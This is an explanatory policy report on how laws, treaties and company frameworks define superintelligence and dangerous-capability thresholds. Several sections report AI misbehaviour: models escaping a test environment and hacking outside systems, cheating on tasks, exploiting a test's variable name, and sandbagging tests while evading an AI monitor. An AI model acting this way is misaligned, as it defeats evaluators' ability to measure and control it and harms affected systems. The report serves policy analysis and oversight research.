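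Finke would make it easier for countries to leave. He recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre has taken, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. He thinks governments are more likely to break a treaty that leaves them too little freedom. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop its weapons programme. Under their draft, a country that left and then tried to build superintelligence would face the same measures, including military force, as one that had never joined.

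## Bans on general or superhuman AI

MIRI's draft treaty limits training compute to prevent superintelligence. A legislature could instead ban superintelligence directly, but it would need a legal definition of something that most people think doesn't exist yet.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently forbid anyone in the United States from building or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write and enforce the rules. The Standard reports that the Senate version (S. 5493) went to the commerce committee and the House version (H.R. 10538) to the oversight committee. Neither had become law by November.

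Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the new Senate, fewer than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them and could change the definition.

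### Two versions of the definition

Sanders and Casar have already changed their definition of superintelligence once. In early September, their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", including AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. According to the sponsors' description, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill they introduced on 23 September covers AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

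The later wording therefore requires a model to exceed humans, not just equal them, and to do so in a majority of fields instead of a broad range. Suppose officials divide mental work into 20 fields and compare a model with working professionals in each. The model is better than the professionals in 7 fields, equal to them in 5 and worse in 8. The summary's wording covers this model because it matches or exceeds the professionals in 12 fields, which is surely a broad range. The later wording doesn't cover it because it exceeds them in only 7 fields, fewer than half.

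Both wordings refer to "human" performance without specifying which humans. If officials instead compared the same model with typical adults, it might beat them in 16 fields, which would make it superintelligent under both wordings.

Whether a model counts as superintelligent also depends on how officials divide up the fields. Suppose mathematics is one of the 7 fields in which the model beats professionals. If officials split it into 8 branches and the model beats professionals in all of them, it now does so in 14 of 27 fields. That is just over half, so the model would count as superintelligent even though its abilities hadn't changed.

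### Whether a 2026 model already qualifies

Sanders announced the bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI released its Astra model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The usual meaning of AGI is very close to the summary's definition of superintelligence. If Brockman was right, the summary's wording would cover Astra. Under the summary, the new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

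Brockman has a commercial reason to describe Astra generously, and the wording as introduced, which compares AI with professionals, is harder to meet. A frontier model can already answer more questions about law, medicine and mathematics than a typical adult, so it might exceed typical adults in most fields if officials mainly assessed written work. The case that it exceeds professionals would be much weaker, especially if the fields included skills such as learning an unfamiliar job over several months. Under the later wording, lawyers could reasonably argue either way about Astra.

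Both wordings set a lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's petition uses the word for AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. A system could be worse than people in almost half of all fields and still meet the Sanders–Casar definition.

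In late November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He evidently didn't think it had arrived yet. But he was describing AI that vastly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field, so his remark is weak evidence about whether any current model meets the bill's lower standard.

### The ability to disempower humanity

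The bill also defines a system as superintelligent if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). This second test doesn't compare the system's performance with that of humans, so nobody has to count fields or choose which humans to use.

The sponsors' examples changed here too. The early summary included "overthrowing or undermining" the US government, while the later description mentions only overthrowing it. A cheap system that writes convincing lies about an election could undermine a government, but overthrowing one would take much more.

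Whether a system has this ability depends partly on the world around it. A model might be able to seize power if it controlled a large bank account and thousands of robots, but not if it ran on a sealed computer. Its chances would also depend on how well a country had protected its power grid and military networks. If engineers fixed enough flaws in those networks, the same model might no longer count as superintelligent under this branch. Officials can't test for this ability by letting the model try to seize power, so they would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

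The bill deals with some of those lesser abilities directly. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests that a developer could sometimes repair a system instead of destroying it.

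A 2026 model is much more likely to have one of these characteristics than to meet either definition of superintelligence. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* adds that one of Meta's models hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access. The sponsors give unauthorised hacking as an example of an ability that the department would have to remove.

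Unless lawmakers confined the precursor ban to general or very large models, it could also apply to narrow AI. The drug-design software that generated nerve agents in Urbina and colleagues' experiment can help design chemical weapons, although it can do little else. A law about weapons could sensibly cover that software, but it would be strange to call it a precursor of superintelligence.

### The pause and the penalties

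The Standard reports that the bill's pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations of compute, a threshold the secretary of the new department would adjust each year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not yet been released. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI. People could presumably keep using products already on the market.

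The restriction on fine-tuning would affect far more people than the staff of the leading companies. Meta's Llama 3 405B is above the threshold, and anyone can download it. A university group that fine-tuned its copy to summarise medical records would break the law. Read literally, the restriction would also stop a company from retraining a released model to refuse requests for help with weapons.

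According to Stan, the pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. These conditions are much easier to check than a scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe, but they have less to do with safety. A president who disliked the pause could choose a secretary who would write weak rules quickly, and senators who supported it could prolong it by refusing to confirm anyone.

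A permanent licensing system would follow. Companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that they would also have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing a system publicly.

The annual adjustment is much faster than the method in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which requires Congress to approve any new definition. But the secretary could either lower the threshold to keep covering the same level of ability or raise it to cover only the largest training runs. The definition of superintelligence doesn't mention compute, so the permanent ban could still cover a dangerous system trained with very little compute.

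People who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that prison terms could apply to company decision-makers and to individuals acting on their own. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. The government could force a company to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and the company could forfeit its intellectual property.

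Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. An engineer who honestly and reasonably believed that a model fell short of the definition would probably not be guilty, which makes the vague wording less unfair. But the same standard could discourage testing, because a company that never measures a model's abilities is less likely to know about the risk.

### Other legal definitions

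The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill of 2025 defines superintelligence more narrowly. In AGORA's text, an AI must meet three conditions or be easy to modify so that it meets them. It can pursue broad objectives on its own for long stretches, match or exceed humans across most domains or tasks, and potentially change its own functions in ways that might evade human control. The early Sanders–Casar summary repeats much of the wording about human performance and easy modification, but not the other two conditions.

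Because the definition requires all three characteristics, it would exclude a system that surpassed every human and ran unsupervised for months but couldn't modify itself. This gap matters little in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which bans nothing on the basis of the definition. Officials would use the definition to advise Congress on whether superintelligence was likely to arise and what to do about it, including possible nationalisation. The compulsory testing depends only on the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

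Alex Sobel, a British member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it. As quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill covers AI that can seriously damage national security through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. The AI doesn't have to be more intelligent than people, or even general. An agent that could only break into networks might qualify if it could shut down the police and emergency services by doing so. Private members' bills like this one rarely become law without the government's support.

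The British bill and the American Sanders–Casar bill also use "precursor" differently. In the British bill, precursors are the resources and inputs that developers could use to build superintelligence. Officials would monitor and restrict these, and could act before training. In the Sanders–Casar bill, precursors are abilities that a finished system displays, so officials could confirm them only once there was a model to examine.

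MIRI's draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The second branch of the Sanders–Casar definition is similar but also covers disempowerment. But the treaty adds a presumption that anyone who trains AI above its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector would only have to establish how much compute a developer had used, without predicting what the finished model could do.

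The table applies the definitions to four imagined systems. The office assistant performs as well as a typical adult in most fields, but worse than professionals. The research agent outperforms typical adults and matches professionals in most fields. It works alone for days but can't modify itself. The hacking agent is better than any human at breaking into networks and poor at everything else. The last system outperforms the best experts in nearly every field, works alone and improves itself.

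| Definition | Office assistant | Research agent | Hacking agent | Self-improving expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar, early summary | Yes, if compared with typical adults | Yes | Only if it could undermine the US government | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar, as introduced | No | Yes, if compared with typical adults | Only if it could overthrow the government | Yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | No | No | No | Yes, if it might evade control |
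| UK bill | No | Probably not | Yes, if it could disable the authorities | Very likely |
| MIRI's draft | No | No | Probably not | Yes, if it could destroy humanity |

All the definitions are likely to cover the last system, and they differ most on the research agent and the hacking agent. Companies are trying to build research agents because a system that can do professional work has great commercial value. Under the Sanders–Casar wording as introduced, selling a research agent could be legal or lead to a long prison sentence, depending on which humans a court compared it with.

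### Whether a ban can be vague

Some people who want to stop superintelligence object to defining it by the harm it could cause. If the test is whether a system could destroy humanity, the only conclusive evidence would come after it had done so. A ban has to take effect much earlier, so it needs a criterion inspectors can measure in advance.

The objectors point to nuclear regulation. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. To catch this before anyone has built a bomb, the agency tracks plutonium by weight and treats 8 kg as roughly the amount that might be enough for a country to make one.

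One reply is that the law tolerates vagueness in many other areas, so it's unclear why vagueness should rule out a ban on general or superhuman AI. American law, for instance, forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition but doesn't define "substantially" as a percentage. Officials review large mergers before they happen, so a vague test can work in advance if an expert body applies it to each case. The licensing system in the Sanders–Casar bill would work similarly.

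Merger officials, however, have an easier job because they can examine two existing companies with years of sales records. The new department would have to judge a plan for a model when even its developers couldn't be sure what it would be able to do. Waiting until training had finished would be too late under a ban on building superintelligence.

Vagueness is also less of a problem when people have no reason to go near the line. Fraud law has hard cases, but most shopkeepers never have to think about them. AI companies compete to build the most capable general systems, so they would constantly work near the limit of a ban on general superhuman ability. The threat of prison might persuade them to stay further from it, but they would also have a strong reason to hire lawyers to argue that each new model was legal.

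Some of this dispute comes from treating a campaign demand as legal text. Campaigners can reasonably call for a ban on AI that could wipe out humanity, to show the public what they want to prevent, but a law has to put that demand into terms an inspector can apply. MIRI's draft includes both a definition that states the aim and a compute limit for inspectors to enforce.

### The warning from assault weapons

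The United States gave the loose phrase "assault weapon" an exact legal definition when it banned such guns from 1994 to 2004. The law listed some guns by make and model, and it also covered any semi-automatic rifle with a detachable magazine and at least two features from a list that included a folding stock, a pistol grip, a flash suppressor and a bayonet mount. Manufacturers responded by removing features, which made the new rifles legal even though they fired the same ammunition just as fast.

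The law's ten-round limit on new magazines was more closely linked to the danger, because it affected how many shots someone could fire before reloading. People could still use the larger magazines they already owned, though.

A list of precursor characteristics could fail in the same way as the list of rifle features. If a law banned any system that can modify its own functions, a company could run two copies of a model, each able to rewrite the other but not itself. Casar's broader description, AI that develops new AI in place of humans, would cover the pair. Banning the ability to help design weapons would be more like banning large magazines, because a developer who removed that ability would also remove some of the danger.

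One way to deal with such tricks is to let an authority enforce the rule's purpose. The authority could treat the two copies as a single system, even though neither modifies itself. American drug law has a similar provision. Chemists used to evade bans by slightly changing a molecule, so in 1986 Congress extended the law to substances that are substantially similar to certain banned drugs and intended for human consumption.

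A rule that gives an authority this much discretion works only if the authority supports its purpose. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models, according to The Standard. He has also told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so in federal documents the term could now cover software as simple as a spam filter. A secretary he appointed might read the ban as narrowly as possible, while one appointed by a president who feared AI might apply it to ordinary chatbots, and a numerical limit would leave less room for either reading.

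### What would correspond to plutonium

The nuclear comparison suggests finding an ingredient that every dangerous system needs and that inspectors can measure. Chips, training compute and model weights are the obvious candidates, but each resembles plutonium in only some respects.

| Question | Plutonium | AI chips | Training compute | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors find and measure it? | Yes, at declared sites | Yes, in large data centres | Mostly from records | They are hard to find, and their size is a poor guide to danger |
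| Can people copy it cheaply? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Does the dangerous amount stay the same? | Very nearly | No, it falls as chips and methods improve | No, it falls as methods improve | No particular amount is dangerous |
| How common are harmless uses? | Limited, mainly as reactor fuel | Very common | Very common | Very common |

Chips are the closest match to nuclear material. They are physical objects that only a few factories can make, and a large cluster uses a lot of electricity. More exactly, they resemble the equipment that makes nuclear material, since chips produce weights in roughly the way a reactor produces plutonium. Unlike plutonium, though, weights can be copied a thousand times once a model is trained, and a thief needs only one copy. Control over chips therefore works best before training. Afterwards it can limit how many copies people run, but not how many exist.

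The dangerous amount of compute also changes over time. The IAEA can keep using its figure of 8 kg of plutonium because the physics of a nuclear explosion stays the same. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell at that rate, 8 kg would become about 300 g after three years and 33 g after five, and inspectors would have to search for much smaller quantities.

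Nobody knows what the initial compute limit for AI should be. Physicists can calculate how much plutonium a bomb needs, and governments have tested the results, but there is no comparable calculation for the compute that would produce a superintelligence, nor a safe way to test one. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore a cautious guess.

The nuclear figure isn't exact either. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a skilled designer can use less. The IAEA's figure allows for material lost in manufacturing, and inspectors use it as a planning quantity, so 7 kg is not a safe amount. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also doesn't define "nuclear weapon". Governments have enforced the treaty for decades without that definition and with only an approximate number, which is good evidence that a ban on superintelligence wouldn't need a perfect definition.

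They could do so partly because they already agreed on what a nuclear weapon was. Few people have argued about whether an object was an atomic bomb, but OpenAI's president and its critics can disagree about whether the same model has human-level intelligence. In a treaty on superintelligence, a chip limit could serve the same purpose as the 8 kg figure, but governments would have to set it without knowing how many chips a dangerous system needs, and lower it as training methods improved.

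## Limits based on tested capabilities

A government could also test whether a finished model can do something dangerous, and restrict it if the results were bad enough, however much compute went into it. The leading AI companies already make many of their own decisions this way. Their published safety frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of tested ability that trigger added safeguards or a halt.

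### From a threat to a test score

OpenAI's biology tests show how a company turns concern about a possible disaster into a measurement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, starts with a scenario in which a novice tries to make a known pathogen. OpenAI assumes that the novice's main obstacle is laboratory work, especially the practical know-how scientists gain from doing experiments. A dangerous model would have to supply that know-how, so OpenAI tests whether its model can.

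One test has 322 questions about problems in virology experiments. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%, and roughly the top fifth scored above 31%, so OpenAI uses 31% as its "indicative threshold". Astra scored 55.8%. OpenAI rates a model High if it can give novices meaningful help, and adds safeguards, including filters that block dangerous answers and bans on users who misuse the model.

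Each step involves a guess. If the hardest part of making a pathogen is getting the materials, a model that knows laboratory work adds less danger than OpenAI assumes. A model that can choose the right statements in an exam may not be able to talk a beginner through an experiment. OpenAI could also have set the level at the average expert's score instead of the top fifth's.

OpenAI treats the number as only one sign among several. Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of the four tests for the High level, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be useful. As a precaution, it classed Astra as High, and it says studies of people working in real laboratories could change this conclusion.

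The 31% mark is exact, but it doesn't determine on its own whether safeguards are required. The threshold for safeguards is defined as meaningful help to novices, and someone has to decide whether the test results show that a model can provide it.

### How the companies word their levels

The table paraphrases five levels from Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. Anthropic's "CB" stands for chemical and biological. The wording of CB-1 comes from *CB Threat Models*, a page of notes on Anthropic's policy, and that of CB-2 from ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. OpenAI's levels are in the Astra system card.

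| Level | What a model at this level can do | Terms that need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to get and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe | "Significantly help", "basic technical backgrounds" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon | "Novel", and how well a model must do a specialist's job |
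| OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) | Give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | "Meaningful", "novice" |
| OpenAI, Critical (biological and chemical) | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or do all the engineering without people | "Highly dangerous", "novel" |
| OpenAI, Critical (cybersecurity) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal | "Many", "hardened", "novel" |

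Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reached the level for weapons if it helped people with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Applying that definition means estimating how many people would try to make a weapon and how much the model would help each of them.

"Significantly help" is hard to apply even when the facts are known. One model might double a beginner's chance of success from 1% to 2%, but 98% of beginners would still fail. Another might raise the chance from 20% to 30%, which is a smaller proportional gain but adds ten times as many successes. "Novel" is just as hard to apply, because one biologist might call a known virus with a few altered genes a new weapon while another calls it a variant of an old one.

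Small changes in wording can also move a threshold. CB-2 used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy changed the test to whether a model can substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but a model that halves the time a team of competent biologists needs, yet can't do the job of the leading specialist they lack, would arguably meet the old threshold and not the new one. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged it to be below CB-2. That judgement is easier to defend under the new wording.

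According to *Section 2* of the same notes, Anthropic has also given yes-or-no thresholds less weight since version 3.0 of the policy and relied more on an overall assessment of risk. In Kaplow's terms, this is a move from a rule towards a standard. One reason is that new models get nearly full marks on many of the tests, so those tests can't show how far above a threshold a model is.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

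On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Although it had only expert opinions and a few days of internal test results, it tightened security and slowed work on the model. Anthropic had set a precedent a year earlier. Its *System card* (2025) describes how it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a higher level for weapons, and released the model with that level's safeguards.

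A "cannot rule out" test puts the burden of proof on the people who think a model is safe. Because a model counts as dangerous when its safety is in doubt, the test misses fewer dangerous models but wrongly flags more safe ones.

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to say that Astra met the definition. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because Astra's training data included some of the flaws. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

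The most direct evidence came from laboratory attacks on real software. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code and common tools, and told its experts not to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took no more than 12 hours to find a way to take full control of a hardened operating system.

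The security company Irregular got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra broke into browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Whether these results meet the definition depends mostly on the words "many" and "hardened". One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, although Astra also found unknown flaws in several other products. The browser test shows that even experts can be wrong about whether a target is hardened until they check which protections are switched on. One could read the same evidence as falling just short of Critical. OpenAI chose the stricter reading and accepted some delay, though the label also advertised how capable its new model was.

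OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite the designation, but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Anthropic's decision on Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month and placed it above CB-1 and below CB-2. Anthropic (2026) put it above CB-1 mostly because it found the model about as capable as earlier ones it had "conservatively" treated as above that level. It had said of another recent model, Mythos 5.1, that it was difficult to be fully confident whether any model passed the CB-1 threshold.

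For CB-2, Anthropic relied on experts who tried to get the model to help them with novel weapons. They found that it struggled to come up with new ideas and sometimes misdescribed research because it had relied on abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area didn't notice. This matters for CB-2 because a team that needs a model to replace a missing specialist has nobody to catch the model's mistakes.

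This evidence is more relevant than an exam score, but outsiders can't easily check it. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1, notes that the decision depended heavily on tests run by people. Two groups of experts could judge the same model differently. Writing about an earlier release in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but thought the process behind it was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for later models.

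Anthropic restricted access to some of Opus 5.5's biology research abilities because people could use them for harm as well as good. It did not apply these restrictions to Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model on the same side of both the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. In practice, there is a further level between CB-1 and CB-2 that the policy doesn't name.

The smallest of the new models, Haiku 5.5, got only automated tests, because Anthropic reasoned that it could not be above CB-2 if stronger models were below that level. That inference is usually safe, but a weaker model can be ahead in a particular skill. Haiku 5.5 was better than Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, though it was poor at using those predictions to design new ones.

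Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research was easier to apply. On an internal test made from engineering problems its staff had solved, Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score 85%. The gap of 29 percentage points was large enough that a moderate error in the test would not have changed the decision.

### How far off a score can be

Some scores are much less certain. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. It calls this the model's "time horizon". Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting these attempts as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. A law restricting models with a time horizon above 40 hours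 would cover GPT-5.6 Sol under the two higher estimates but not the lowest.

A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task honestly, which is a reason to exclude the attempt when testing whether the model can replace an engineer. But finding an unauthorised way to reach a goal is itself worrying, which is a reason to include the attempt when testing whether the model can be controlled.

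The software around a model can make almost as much difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, which ARC Prize tests with the same standard software. The higher score is more relevant to a limit on danger, since an attacker would use the best software available.

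Refusals create a similar problem. OpenAI's indicative threshold on a 60-question test of practical biology knowledge is 80%. Astra scored 63.3% if its refusals counted as wrong answers and 90% if they counted as right ones. OpenAI uses the higher figure to be cautious, but a developer that used the lower one could honestly report that its model was below the threshold.

Chance also matters when a test is too expensive to repeat more than a few times. In a simulated network attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The obvious estimate of its success rate is 30%, but a model with a true rate of 6.7% would succeed three or more times in about one of every 40 sets of ten attempts. A model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about equally often. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 7% to 65%. With 30 successes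 in 100 attempts, it would run from 21% to 40%.

Suppose a rule restricted any model that succeeded at least four times in ten. A model with a true success rate of 50% would score three or fewer, and escape the rule, with a probability of

(1 + 10 + 45 + 120) ÷ 2¹⁰ = 176 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 17%

An attacker may also need only one success. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Even at 7% per attempt, it is about half. A threshold therefore has to specify how many attempts the model gets. ExploitBench, for example, gives credit for whatever a model achieves in any of five attempts.

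Test designers make mistakes too. OpenAI used to test whether models could pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. It did not tell the models that only one would, but some versions saved during training worked this out from the name of a computer variable, which included "single_true". OpenAI has now retired the test.

### What a low score leaves open

Testers can observe only what they manage to get a model to do. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on Astra's abilities because better prompts, more time or further training might reveal more. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, while a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

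Testers can narrow the gap by trying harder. For its most dangerous biology tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of Astra, trained to answer requests that the public version would refuse. On a test of predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the public version 0.42. Both scores were well below 0.75, the indicative threshold OpenAI chose after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

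The gap is harder to close for models that anyone can download. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. People may then end up using a model quite different from the one that passed the tests. Toh and Jain want developers to show that a model's safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning before the model gets the widest access.

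A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, which would have put it below a threshold of, say, 75%. OpenAI also used an AI monitor to look for sandbagging in Astra's written reasoning. When Astra was told to avoid detection, the monitor caught less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol.

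OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model secretly tried to sandbag (deliberately hold back). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade its monitors. They contain no evidence that Astra held back on the tests that decided its level. But a model has to notice that it is being tested before it can choose to hold back, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use.

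### Testing before there is a model

A capability test requires a trained model, which is a small problem for a rule about who may use a model but a serious one for a ban on creating it. By the time OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, Astra already existed, and someone could have stolen its weights or let it escape. Testing itself can also be dangerous. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking test at the time.

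Developers can reduce the delay by testing copies of a model saved during training. If the success rate on some dangerous task has risen from 10% to 25% to 40% over the last three copies, they can stop training before it reaches 50%. This works if the ability grows steadily and the tests are quick, but less well if a later stage of training or better software suddenly makes the model much more capable. Tests can also be slow. Astra's browser attack took 41 hours in all, and tests by human experts can take longer.

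A capability threshold alone is therefore of little use to people who want to prevent superintelligence, which is one reason MIRI's draft treaty relies on compute limits.

### A year behind the best model

Some definitions compare models with each other instead of setting a fixed level of ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the developers of frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind" the best on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar definition, which covers any general-purpose model that outperforms every other model in wide use for at least 12 months.

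A definition set relative to the best current model never needs a new number, but the level of capability it covers rises as models improve. Suppose the best model scored 80 points a year ago, scores 100 today and will score 120 a year from now. A model that scores 85 is at the frontier today but won't be in a year, though its abilities won't have changed. If models that score 70 or more can help novices make weapons, the definition already misses a dangerous model that scores 75. If only models that score 110 or more can do so, none of the models it covers today are dangerous in this way.

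The number of models covered also depends on the speed of progress. If scores rise by 20 points a year, the definition covers models scoring from 80 to 100, but if they rise by 2 points a year, it covers only those from 98 to 100. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown could leave very few systems covered. The choice of tests also affects which models are covered, because a model can match the best at coding but be 18 months behind in mathematics.

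Unreleased models are another difficulty. The Forum's definition excludes them, since it compares a model only with those in wide use. Brundage and colleagues compare a model with the state of the art, which may be one that a company has not released. That company's competitors then could not know whether they were a year behind.

Brundage and colleagues recognise that a definition based on general ability leaves out narrow systems with dangerous skills. They suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks, so that a system could qualify by meeting any one of them. They also want the threshold to be easy to change, and suggest that knowledgeable regulators could quickly exempt models it covers by mistake.

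A moving threshold, like a compute limit that rises with the largest training run, suits rules aimed at the newest models better than rules aimed at a fixed danger. For Brundage and colleagues' purpose, a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary audit. But if a ban on models that help novices make weapons used a moving threshold, it could stop covering a model that was still just as dangerous.

### Why defenders prefer tests to compute

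Defenders of capability thresholds can accept most of these problems and still argue that the tests measure something much closer to the harm than compute. In the table of ten imagined systems, no compute limit could separate the harmless translation model from the small model distilled from a hacking agent. A test of breaking into networks could, because the distilled model would pass it and the translation model would fail, whatever its size.

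General test scores don't fully replace tests of specific dangers. Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12 on an index that combines many tests, but Anthropic estimates that Sonnet 5.5 is much less able to help develop new weapons, so it gave the two models different safeguards. Toh and Jain rank compute as the cheapest and least accurate measure, followed by general benchmarks and then tests for dangerous abilities, which are the most expensive and most accurate.

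The defenders can also answer the objection about measurement error. A developer may know a model's training compute to within a few per cent, but that precision doesn't help much if nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous. An uncertain measurement of hacking ability can be more informative than an exact measurement of compute. Errors matter mainly for models near a threshold, and a regulator can require the safeguards for those models unless the developer rules out the danger.

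That reply is convincing about what to do with a model that experts have tested thoroughly, but less so about how to find dangerous models. Anthropic reserved its human-run weapons tests for models more capable than Haiku 5.5, and developers and hobbyists produce far more modified models than the few specialist groups could examine. A regulator would still need an easier way to decide which ones to test.

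## Limits based on autonomy, generality and forbidden behaviour

A regulator could look at what kind of system a developer is building, instead of testing for dangerous skills one at a time. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would let companies build systems with one or two of these properties, under increasing supervision, and make it very hard to build one with all three.

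### Three properties and five tiers

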